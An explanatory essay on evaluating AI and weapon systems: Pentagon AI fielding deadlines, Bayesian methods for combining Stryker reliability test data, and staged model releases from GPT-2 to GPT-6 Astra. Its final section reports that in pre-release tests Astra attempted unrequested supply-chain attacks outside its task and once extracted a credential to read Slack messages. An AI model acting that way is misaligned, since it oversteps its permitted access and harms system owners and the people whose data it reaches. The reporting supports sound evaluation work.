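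A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the creation of standard test methods but did not fund the work of ensuring that AI is reliable or name an office to do it, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary critical of the Pentagon's approach.

The gap affects military targeting as well as office work. The same commentary reports that US Central Command used Claude, a generative model made by Anthropic, through the Maven targeting system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

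The manual's four datasets would be hard to apply to a chatbot without changes. The government usually can't search a vendor's training data to confirm that it doesn't contain a test question. A chatbot also does many different tasks, and its answers can be wrong in more ways than a label can. But the department could write questions about internal documents that have never been public, have specialists grade the answers, and keep the questions and answers from the vendor. It would have to run the questions where the vendor can't store them, or the vendor would soon have the withheld set.

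### What fits into 30 days

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that leaves little time for this. It directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes meeting that deadline a primary criterion for choosing future models. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board could presumably waive the manual, which is departmental policy, but not the initial operational test that the law requires for major weapon programmes.

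For a new version of a chatbot that staff already use, the evidence might divide roughly like this:

| Evidence | Possible within 30 days? |
|---|---|
| Scores of the old and new versions on a withheld question set | Yes, if the questions and graders are ready |
| Red teaming with the department's own tools and filters | A first round |
| A trial with several hundred staff | Enough to find common faults, but not rare ones or growing over-reliance |
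| A new question set for an unfamiliar military task | Seldom |
| A field exercise with ordinary units | Seldom, unless one is already due |
| How the vendor trained the model and what it changed | Only if the vendor supplies it |
| Capability tests with safeguards off | Mostly from the vendor |

The department could gain time by getting access to a model before its public release, though it would then have to check that the vendor hadn't changed the model since. When the government can't query a model separately from the product around it, the February guidebook suggests testing the whole system for typical weaknesses, such as oversensitivity to small changes in the input. Such tests can't establish what data the vendor trained the model on.

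A trial without serious mistakes would also not rule out many of them in deployment. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI, had reached 1.7 million users by July 2026. By the rule of three, if 1,000 trial answers contained no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, one request per user per day would lead to about 5,100 serious mistakes a day.

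The first additions to the portal took far longer than 30 days. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon join Google's Gemini there, but neither was available until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In June, OpenAI still expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The department's target counts from a model's public release, so these dates don't prove that the department missed it. Adding a new vendor also probably takes longer than updating an existing one's product.

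According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), ChatGPT arrived after months of security testing. Both new products cleared Impact Level 5, a standard for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. Security testing is different from testing the quality of answers, since a chatbot could keep a document secure and still summarise it wrongly.

### Speed and the users' needs

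The strategy presents military AI as a race. It says models are improving so fast that troops shouldn't have to use old ones, and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't behave entirely as intended. It calls for the department to give users AI tools, collect their feedback within days and keep updating the tools.

Testers also have a good reason to want speed, since a slow evaluation may describe a model that the vendor has already replaced. Even the commentary in War on the Rocks agrees that the department needed to remove many of its old barriers, and reports that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. Vincent describes ChatGPT's main use on the portal as document work, such as planning and administration. A person can often check these drafts, so a long wait may do more harm than the occasional mistake.

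Critics of the 30-day target doubt that a vendor's tests can substitute for the military's own. War on the Rocks argues that the department relies on vendors' benchmarks because it lacks independent ones. It also cites a benchmark on which leading models made up information in roughly 27 to 85% of answers to short factual questions, although vendors may since have replaced those models. Because the rates vary so much between models, the department can't assume that a new model will be as reliable as the one it replaces.

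The system around the model can also differ. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the portal's version of Gemini checks its answers against stored Google search results to reduce fabrication, but that some service members worry the results could introduce errors. A vendor's score for the model alone wouldn't measure that risk. Some users found the portal good for memos and slides but doubted that it could do more for the military than an ordinary commercial product. The National Academies found a similar mismatch in commercial tools for maintaining AI models, many of which are designed for a constant, fast connection that units near the front may not have.

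Users can learn things from their own tests that they can't learn from a vendor's. In evaluations by the army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to the same commentary. Those figures date from 2024 and the gap may have closed since, but a commander would need this kind of comparison to decide how far to trust the system. The commentary also argues that skipping such tests can eventually slow adoption, because soldiers stop using tools that fail in ways nobody warned them about.

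The two sides are closer on office work than on targeting. The department could use the portal's records to learn which tasks staff bring to it, build a withheld question set with the same mix of tasks, and test every new version on it well within 30 days of release. A targeting tool also needs trials with ordinary analysts, under time pressure and with faulty inputs, and the department would struggle to prepare those trials in that time.

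## The Stryker vehicle: combining data from two kinds of test

An operational test is usually short, so it may produce too few failures to estimate the failure rate precisely. The developmental tests before it often produce far more data, but under different conditions. Statisticians have tried several methods of combining the two sources to estimate how reliable the US Army's Stryker is in the field. The Stryker is a family of wheeled armoured vehicles built on the same chassis. The base version carries infantry, and other versions add equipment such as a mine plough or a mortar.

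The army required Strykers to average at least 1,000 miles between "system aborts", failures that take a vehicle out of service. This is hard to prove with one test. If the chance of failure per mile is constant, testers need about 3,000 miles without an abort to be 95% confident that a vehicle meets the requirement. The National Academies' *Combining Information in Practice* calculates that a vehicle averaging 1,500 miles between aborts would pass such a test only 13.5% of the time, and one averaging 3,000 miles would pass 37% of the time. Allowing a few failures improves those odds but requires many more miles of testing.

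That chapter comes from a panel of the National Research Council, the Academies' working arm, which advised the army on testing the Stryker in reports published in 2003 and 2004. The panel suggested a less strict standard, "reliability assurance", which draws on developmental tests, contractors' tests, training exercises, similar vehicles and engineers' judgement as well as the operational test. It thought data on some measures were much easier to combine than data on others. If a Stryker fits into a C-130 transport aircraft during a training exercise, it will fit during a war. But whether the crew survives an attack depends on the mission, so the panel warned against simply adding results from training raids to those from operational ones.

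Earlier results can also help testers choose what to test. The National Academies' *Examples of Combining Information* describes a comparison between a Stryker force and an ordinary light infantry force across two missions, two levels of intensity, two kinds of terrain and two pairs of companies. Testing every combination would take 32 trials. If the testers already know that the choice of companies hardly changes the effects of the other factors, 16 are enough. This is less risky than using earlier results in the final estimate, because all the performance figures still come from new trials.

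### The tests of 2003

*Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, a 2015 study by Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, made the Stryker data public. In the developmental tests of 2003, Strykers drove 192,793 miles and had 131 system aborts, an average of 1,472 miles per abort. In the operational test they drove 66,749 miles and had 68 aborts, an average of 982 miles per abort.

The operational test lasted only two weeks and used crews like those in the field. The roads and mission lengths also differed. Reliability fell by a third, which is unsurprising given these differences. Dickinson and colleagues report that it typically falls by 20 to 50% between the two phases in vehicle programmes.

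For some versions, the operational test provided very little information about reliability. The six commander's vehicles had one abort in a total of 8,494 miles, so the standard method, which divides miles by aborts, gave an average of 8,494 miles between aborts. None of the six had driven more than about 2,000 miles, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1,525 to 335,495 miles. In the developmental tests, the same version had averaged less than 2,200 miles between aborts.

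### Full pooling

The simplest way to combine the tests is to pool their miles and aborts. Across both kinds of test, the Strykers had 199 aborts in 259,542 miles, or one every 1,304 miles. By this measure the family appears to meet the requirement comfortably, although it fell slightly short in the operational test. Three quarters of the pooled miles come from the developmental tests, so the result mostly reflects how the vehicles performed there.

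Pooling assumes that results from the two tests are interchangeable. Suppose, for example, that a system fails in 5 of 100 developmental trials and 3 of 20 operational ones. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes what the analyst believes about the failure rate before seeing the data, and then updates it. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which has the same effect on the estimate as adding one failure and one success to the data.

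The estimated failure rate is (3 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 18.2% from the operational trials alone and (8 + 1) / (120 + 2) = 7.4% from all the trials pooled. Pooling narrows the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability if the assumptions are right, from 5.4–36.3% to 3.5–12.6%. But the pooled interval excludes the operational estimate of 18.2%.

The panel advises analysts to check whether the samples are compatible before pooling them, and warns that such checks easily miss moderate differences in small samples. Here, even if the two failure rates were equal, at least three of the eight failures would occur in the 20 operational trials about 13% of the time. An analyst using the usual 5% threshold would therefore see no reason against pooling, even though the observed failure rate tripled in the operational trials.

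### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical model gives each group its own failure rate but treats the rates as coming from a common distribution. It uses the data to estimate how widely the rates vary. The estimates end up close to the pooled figure if the groups appear similar, and close to each group's own results if they differ a lot. Estimates for groups with little data move the most toward the pooled figure.

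In the example there are only two groups, the developmental and operational trials, and two rates say little about how widely such rates vary. The analyst's prior for that variation would largely determine the answer. The Stryker has more versions to compare, so Dickinson and colleagues could build a more useful model:

1. Each version has its own typical distance between aborts in developmental testing, and these distances come from a common distribution.
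2. To get a version's typical distance in operational testing, the model multiplies its developmental distance by a factor δ, which is the same for every version.
3. The distances driven before each abort follow a Weibull distribution, which lets the chance of failure per mile rise or fall as a vehicle goes on driving. The standard analysis uses an exponential distribution, in which that chance is constant.

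They estimated δ at 0.83 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 1.26), which corresponds to distances 17% shorter in the operational test. The data therefore didn't rule out an improvement, but the probability of no improvement was 83% under the model.

The table gives the estimated miles between aborts in operational conditions, with 95% intervals where available. The first and last columns come from the original study and differ in both the data used and the distribution assumed. The study also compares the methods using the exponential distribution throughout, and shows those results in a chart. The middle column approximates that comparison with a simple calculation from the published totals. The calculation assumes an exponential distribution and gives each vehicle version its own abort rate, with a single factor for all versions relating the rates in the two tests.

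| Version | Operational data only, exponential | Both tests, exponential | Both tests, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 857 (616–1,230) | About 930 | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Engineer vehicle | 290 (170–545) | About 410 | 608 (344–1,043) |
| Commander's vehicle | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | About 1,980 | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Medical vehicle | No estimate; at least 657 | No estimate | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

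The estimate for the commander's vehicle improves most. It falls to a believable figure, and the upper limit of its interval drops from more than 300,000 miles to about 5,300. The medical vehicle had no developmental data and no aborts in the operational test, so its estimate, which has a very wide interval, depends almost entirely on the vehicle's resemblance to the other versions.

The infantry carrier already had 35 operational aborts, and the developmental data add little. Most of the increase from 857 to 1,302 miles comes from changing the distribution used to model the distances between failures. Whether the carrier appears to meet the 1,000-mile requirement therefore depends more on that choice than on including the developmental tests. Dickinson and colleagues found that the Weibull distribution fitted the data better, but thought the exponential could still be reasonable for estimating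 averages. Both of the carrier's intervals in the table include 1,000 miles, so neither analysis establishes whether it meets the requirement.

The engineer vehicle shows the danger of using one factor for every version. It averaged 717 miles between aborts in developmental testing and 290 in the operational test, a fall of 60%. The combined estimates are higher than 290 because the model applies the same proportional drop to this vehicle as to the others. If soldiers were breaking its mine-clearing equipment in ways that the developmental drivers hadn't, part of the resulting unreliability would be treated as chance variation.

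Dickinson and colleagues conclude that combining the tests made the estimates more accurate and more precise. The gain in precision is clear for versions with few operational failures. The gain in accuracy is harder to establish because they didn't compare the estimates with later field records. Even so, their conclusion that the commander's vehicle doesn't average 8,494 miles is convincing.

Such a model can include other assumptions that are easy to miss. In *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman reanalysed the Stryker data with a factor that could only lie between 0 and 1, so the vehicles could never appear more reliable in operational testing than in developmental testing. They also analysed an invented family of four vehicles, assuming that engineers' repairs improved reliability between phases. Their model showed clear improvement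 in all four vehicles, while the standard analysis showed it in only two. They acknowledged that the assumption made the results more definite and called for checks on how much it affected them.

### A power prior

A power prior uses the developmental data at a fraction of their full weight. The analyst raises the likelihood of these data (their probability under each possible failure rate) to a power *a* between 0 and 1, hence the name. With *a* = 0 the developmental data have no effect, and with *a* = 1 the result is full pooling.

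For trials that can only succeed or fail, and with a uniform prior as the starting point, the estimate is

failure rate = (1 + x + *a*y) / (2 + n + *a*m)

where x is the number of failures in n operational trials and y the number in m developmental trials. In the example, a weight of one-fifth turns 5 failures in 100 developmental trials into the equivalent of 1 in 20. The estimate is then (1 + 3 + 1) / (2 + 20 + 20) = 11.9%.

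| Weight of developmental data | Equivalent developmental data | Estimated failure rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 18.2% | 5.4–36.3% |
| 1/5 | 1 failure in 20 trials | 11.9% | 4.1–23.1% |
| 1 | 5 failures in 100 trials | 7.4% | 3.5–12.6% |

The same 120 trials can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than two. If the system must fail in fewer than 10% of uses, any weight above 0.36 gives an estimate that meets the requirement.

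### Choosing the weight

The best justification for a weight would be a record of earlier systems showing that developmental results at that weight had predicted failure rates in the field. Without such a record, the analyst has to choose a weight by judging how similar the two tests were in equipment, conditions and users, since no one can calculate the right weight from a description of how the tests differed. It makes sense to fix the weight before the operational test, because afterwards the analyst could pick the one that gives the answer they want.

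*Bayesian Methods*, the Pentagon guidance from DOT&E, says that analysts should take the relevance of earlier data into account when deciding how much weight to give it. The master test plan must describe how the analysts intend to use the data. DOT&E also tells them to avoid priors so strong that the operational results can hardly change the conclusion, and to repeat the analysis with different assumptions.

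In one of the National Academies panel's examples, experts believe that a system fails about 5% of the time and almost certainly less than 25%. The panel expressed this belief as a prior with the same weight as 2 failures in 40 trials. If the system then fails in 10 of 20 operational trials, the combined estimate of its failure rate is 12 / 60 = 20%, compared with 50% in the operational trials alone. The panel concluded that in such a case somebody should examine how the experts arrived at their opinion.

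A weight that seems cautious can also be too high when there is a lot of developmental data. Suppose the testers had run 1,000 developmental trials with 50 failures, instead of 100 with 5. At a weight of one-fifth, these would count as 200 trials, ten times as many as in the operational test, and the estimate would fall from 11.9% to 6.3%. To give the developmental data the same influence as before, the analyst would have to cut the weight to one-fiftieth. A weight is therefore easier to judge by the number of trials it represents than by the fraction itself.

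Giving the developmental trials too little weight wastes information. If the system fails equally often in both settings, ignoring those trials leaves an upper limit of 36% when the data could support one of about 13%. The army might then pay for trials it doesn't need, or reject a good system.

Reducing the weight of the developmental data is also the wrong remedy if operational conditions raise the failure rate by a predictable amount. Suppose earlier vehicles consistently failed twice as often in operational tests as in developmental ones. A developmental rate of 5% would then suggest an operational rate of 10%, but a power prior would still pull the estimate towards 5%, though less strongly than if the developmental data had full weight. The National Academies panel suggests estimating the ratio from earlier systems here and applying it to the new one. Analysts can trust the ratio more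 if it has stayed roughly constant across many systems.

Analysts can also use a normalised power prior, which treats the weight as another unknown and estimates it from the data together with the failure rate. This works poorly with as few trials as in the example, because the data barely influence the weight. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the average weight is 0.5 before the operational trials and about 0.47 after them. The resulting estimate of the failure rate is about 10%.

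The mathematical form of the prior also affects how much external information the analysis uses. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) applies two versions of the method to a medical test for premature birth. With the same data, one version used 4.4% of the external information on average and the other used 21.6%. The paper argues that the higher figure better reflects how compatible the data were, but a reader who saw only one result wouldn't know how much it depended on the version used.

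### Comparing the methods

*Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) describes the practical trade-offs between three methods that the research team applied to the Stryker. A hierarchical model suits analysis after testing has finished, but analysts have to refit the whole model whenever new results arrive. With a fixed weight, they can use the result of each phase as the starting point for the next. A normalised power prior requires fewer assumptions from the analyst but much more computation.

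Members of the team later published a fuller comparison, *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (Krometis, Provost and colleagues, 2025). They estimated the Stryker's reliability with several Bayesian methods and measured how each assumption affected the results. They found the approach promising when realistic tests are scarce, but stressed that the results are defensible only if the assumptions are careful and justifiable. They didn't recommend one method for every programme, and Dickinson and colleagues had also warned that no single model works everywhere.

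Freeman and Kerr also report work on stopping a test early, once the combined data show with enough confidence that a vehicle has met or failed its requirement. The team calculated how many miles of driving this could have saved for each version of the Stryker. Stopping early could save many miles for a reliable vehicle, but it makes the choice of weight more important. If the developmental data count for too much, the test could end before ordinary soldiers have driven far enough to expose a problem.

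### Why testers rarely combine results

Fronczyk and colleagues write that nearly every published reliability analysis of a major weapon uses only the last test phase, usually because that phase tested the most representative version of the system. This is a sensible reason to give the last phase more weight, but not to ignore the earlier phases completely.

A more mundane obstacle, the panel found, was that the Pentagon didn't keep test data in an accessible archive with enough information about the circumstances of each test. According to the National Academies' *Prerequisites for Combining Information*, this was true even for earlier stages of the same system's development. To reuse an old result, an analyst needs to know the weather, terrain and mission, which parts failed and how mechanics had repaired them. Because engineers keep changing a system during development, the record also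 has to identify the exact design in each test.

The panel thought the department neglected archiving because it saw test data mainly as a way to decide whether a system could move to the next stage. It recommended that the department fund an archive, and suggested paying the running costs with a small percentage of each major programme's development budget. Some databases, including one run by the army's test command, already met part of the need. The panel also saw no clear evidence that the services' test agencies had the statistical expertise to combine data well.

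Even a good dataset like the Stryker records can require a lot of work. Nine aborts had a recorded distance of zero miles because mechanics had discovered a second failure while repairing the first. Dickinson and colleagues had to estimate when the second failures had occurred. Their results changed little with different estimates, but this step further complicated an analysis that already involved far more than dividing miles by aborts.

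Other sources can be even harder to reconcile. The National Academies' *Linking Information Across the Acquisition Process* notes that test results, simulations and expert opinions come in different formats and often answer related but different questions. It adds that most test analysts don't know the statistical methods needed to combine them.

Even perfect records can't remove the differences between test phases. In the panel's hypothetical example, a developmental test on a track reveals ten ways a vehicle can fail. In the operational test, which takes place in three other environments, four of the ten appear more often, along with one that nobody had seen. Changing the weight given to the track data could not have revealed the new fault. The panel therefore suggests estimating the rate of each type of failure separately and accounting for the chance that engineers have already fixed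 it, which at least makes a new type easy to notice.

### Which assumptions carry over to AI

The Stryker analysis depends on the army having made no major changes to the vehicles between late developmental testing and the operational test. AI developers often change a model between tests, but they can rerun many tests on the new version overnight, whereas the army couldn't easily drive another 190,000 miles. It therefore makes more sense to replace the old version's scores than to include them at a reduced weight.

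A developer can't replace the records of real users as easily. If a bank has six months of data on an AI assistant and the developer then releases a slightly different version, a power prior would be a reasonable way to keep some of that information. But it is hard to decide what counts as slightly different. For military systems, the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) suggests full operational tests only after substantial changes, and limited tests of how the parts work together after smaller ones. This approach works best when a new component has a separate, additive effect on the system. Further training can change an AI model's behaviour on tasks the developer didn't mean to affect, so the old user data might deserve little weight even after a minor update.

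AI products built on one model resemble the Stryker versions built on one chassis. A company could use a hierarchical statistical model and the records of its other assistants to estimate how often a new assistant makes mistakes. It would need records from a fair number of assistants, since the company could learn little from two or three about how much such products vary.

The assumption of one common factor between tests is less likely to hold for AI systems. Filters may prevent almost all of one kind of failure in use, while vague requests from real users make another kind more common. Vehicles usually become less reliable in operational tests, but an AI model may fail less often in use because its developer chose unusually difficult test questions. A statistical model like that of Fronczyk and colleagues, which rules out any improvement, would then give the wrong answer. The company would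 do better to estimate a failure rate for each type of request and weight those rates by how often each type occurs in real use.

The simple formulas also assume that trials are independent, but AI test questions and repeated requests from one user often aren't. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to relax this assumption for software using conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they actually hold and calculate the most pessimistic reliability claim that the evidence allows. This could help with accidental failures, but hostile users are a further difficulty because they keep trying new prompts until one works and then tell others. Their success rate could rise quickly without any change to the model.

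The amounts of data are also far more unequal for AI. An automated test might produce 100,000 answers, compared with 500 from a trial with users. At a weight of one-fifth, the automated answers would still count as 20,000 answers and far outweigh the 500 from the user trial. To give the two sources equal influence, the developer would have to set the weight at 0.005.

Testers can weight and combine two results only if both measure the same thing. The Stryker testers counted system aborts in both phases, using the same definition. An AI model's success rate at dangerous tasks with its safeguards off measures something different from how often customers will come to harm, so the developer should report it separately. For the bank's assistant, the company could reasonably combine the rate of wrong account balances in a rehearsal with the rate in letters that clerks later sent, if it tested the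 same version and checked the letters in the same way.

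## Staged release: from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

A developer can test ordinary uses of a model before release, but some requests come only from outside users with their own purposes. One way to learn about those requests is to give some of these users early access. In a staged release, a developer gives successively larger groups access to a model, or to more capable versions of it, and decides between stages whether to continue. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which it published, and in 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, which it kept on servers under its control. OpenAI could undo far less of the GPT-2 release because it had published the model.

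### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). One concern was fake news stories, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Over nine months, OpenAI published four versions, each with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than the last. OpenAI's August summary, *GPT-2* (2019), lists the sizes of the first three.

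| Month in 2019 | Parameters | New evidence the stage could produce | Decision it could inform | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | How people used a weak version | Whether to publish the next size | The small model and a paper |
| May | 355 million | Whether misuse grew as the text improved | Whether to publish the next size | The medium model |
| August | 774 million | Misuse of a version close to the best | Whether to publish the full model | The large model, a technical report and a standard contract for sharing models with partners |
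| November | 1.5 billion | Use of the full model, and how well others could detect its text | How to release later models | The full model and its code |

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019, OpenAI expected to publish the full version within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

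Those partners were outside researchers who studied the models by agreement with OpenAI. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and found that it could then produce similar propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate on text from the full model.

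The credibility scores describe a typical text, but a propagandist could generate a hundred texts and use the best one. Getting the scores also didn't require a public release, since partners could compare the model sizes privately. The public stages could reveal actual misuse, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of it. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who pass off machine-written text as their own try not to be noticed.

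By November other groups had published larger language models, which weakened the case for holding GPT-2 back. OpenAI said it kept to its original schedule anyway, to give other developers a "test case" of a complete staged release. The last interval was therefore partly a trial of the release method, and it's hard to say what finding would have changed the outcome.

Some of the press thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger from the start, a view expressed in the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). But an uneventful release is what we would expect if the model had never been dangerous, and also if the delay had given people time to prepare.

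### Staging by size, users or function

The stages of GPT-2's release differed in model size. Anyone could download each version, so the early users included anyone who wanted to try it, whether out of curiosity or ill intent. But a small model may reveal little about a large one. If the 124-million-parameter version can't sustain an argument for a page, observing its users won't show whether people would use page-long arguments to deceive.

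A developer can instead keep the model the same and widen the group of users. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6, as a limited preview, and planned to continue testing with partners while it prepared for wider availability. A preview like this gives evidence about the model that the developer intends to release widely, but from users the company has picked.

The remaining option is to stage the release by permitted function. Everyone gets the model, but it refuses certain kinds of work for most users, and the developer relaxes the refusals for people it has vetted. A bank could similarly let all clerks use its assistant to draft letters but only let senior clerks send them without review. The bank could then use the junior clerks' records to judge the quality of the drafts, but not to learn what happens when letters go out unread.

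Staging by user or by function works only if the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, anyone could copy them, run the model on their own computer and train it further, and OpenAI could neither delete the copies nor see what people did with them. If the August version had proved useful to fraudsters, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release, but the August version would have stayed in circulation. A company that keeps the weights private and offers the model over the internet can record what people ask, close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model.

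Publishing weights does help testing, because outsiders can study the model without asking permission. OpenAI gave this as a reason for the November release, saying that researchers with the full model could learn to detect its output.

Anthropic staged a release by user in 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations. Organisations with this kind of access can test a model on their own software, which no benchmark contains, and may fix flaws before attackers find them. Their use provides little evidence about attackers, because the restriction is meant to keep attackers out.

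Restricting one model also gains less time once another company has a similar one. Anthropic could still decide who used Mythos Preview, but it no longer had the only model of that strength. On the expert-level tasks in a 95-task cyber suite used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 came next at 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

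### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

OpenAI staged the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, by both user and function. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

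On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI gave the warning before it had finished testing the model, so it could tighten controls on its own staff's work with Astra in the meantime.

A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* gives 78.5% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

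A perfect score can also mean that the answers were in the training data. OpenAI was concerned about this, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws became public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cutoff of 30 April. On what appears to be the same test, Astra later got its own code to run in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The drop from 100% shows that the first score was a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar targets. It doesn't measure contamination, because the new flaws may have been harder.

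Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model and that the added safeguards were good enough for release.

The stages that followed overlapped, and some lasted only days:

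| Stage | New evidence it could produce | Decision it could inform | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early internal tests, to 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical | Stricter controls on development | The warning |
| Further tests and expert attacks, August | Working attacks on protected systems | The Critical designation and the limits on release | OpenAI's account of 1 September |
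| AISI's tests before release | Behaviour in settings that OpenAI hadn't designed | Whether the safeguards were adequate | AISI's study of 28 September |
| Vetted organisations and alpha testers, from 3 September | Real defensive work, and how often safeguards interrupt it | How far to extend advanced functions | The system card, written before this stage |
| Paying customers, from 4 September | Everyday requests, and strangers' attempts to get around refusals | Adjusting filters and refusals | Later additions to the system card |

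Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's first customers belonged to Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence. Only a handful of partners got the most advanced cyber functions, according to Fortune (2026). The version for everyone else would review code for security problems but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of an attack.

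Astra reached the selected organisations on 3 September, and Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that it was reaching Business customers and Pro subscribers a day later. GPT-2's stages were about three months apart. In one day OpenAI could have caught an outage or an obvious fault, but hardly a pattern of misuse, so for ordinary functions the order of access probably did more to spread the load than to inform a decision. The limits on advanced cyber functions lasted longer, and OpenAI could use records from the alpha testers to choose whom to admit next.

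The alpha testers also differed from the public both in who they were and in what the model would do for them. If they caused fewer incidents, nobody could tell whether the reason was more careful users or the choice of functions. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by having a few vetted organisations use the restricted version.

### Two tests of the same model

In a simulation that AISI ran before release, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that Astra's rate was also well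 above GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI had run a similar test and found the opposite. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and placed decoys nearby to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests according to *Path to Astra* and 48% according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The two pages describe the measure slightly differently, which may explain the gap. Neither percentage comes with the number of tests, so we can't put an upper limit on Astra's true rate. Even 100 tests without such an attack would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

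The two tests could both be right, because a model can behave well around one kind of temptation and badly around another. OpenAI had based its test on the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had also trained Astra to respect restrictions. That training may have worked best in situations like the one OpenAI had in mind. For that reason, AISI's simulation was an independent check, much like a withheld test set.

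AISI ran its tests with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the 29.2% figure describes what the model might do if the filters missed something, and doesn't predict what it would do for customers. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring that covers the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, and this may well have caught such attacks. Measuring that would have required running the same simulation with the safeguards on.

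For a third source of evidence, OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming tool, and counted serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, gives 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. That is about 1 in 1,600 tasks against 1 in 740, and if the tasks were independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one case it extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages.

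Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Astra had also gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials hadn't asked for changes to its safeguards, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Without an account of what the officials tested, the review adds little evidence about the safeguards.

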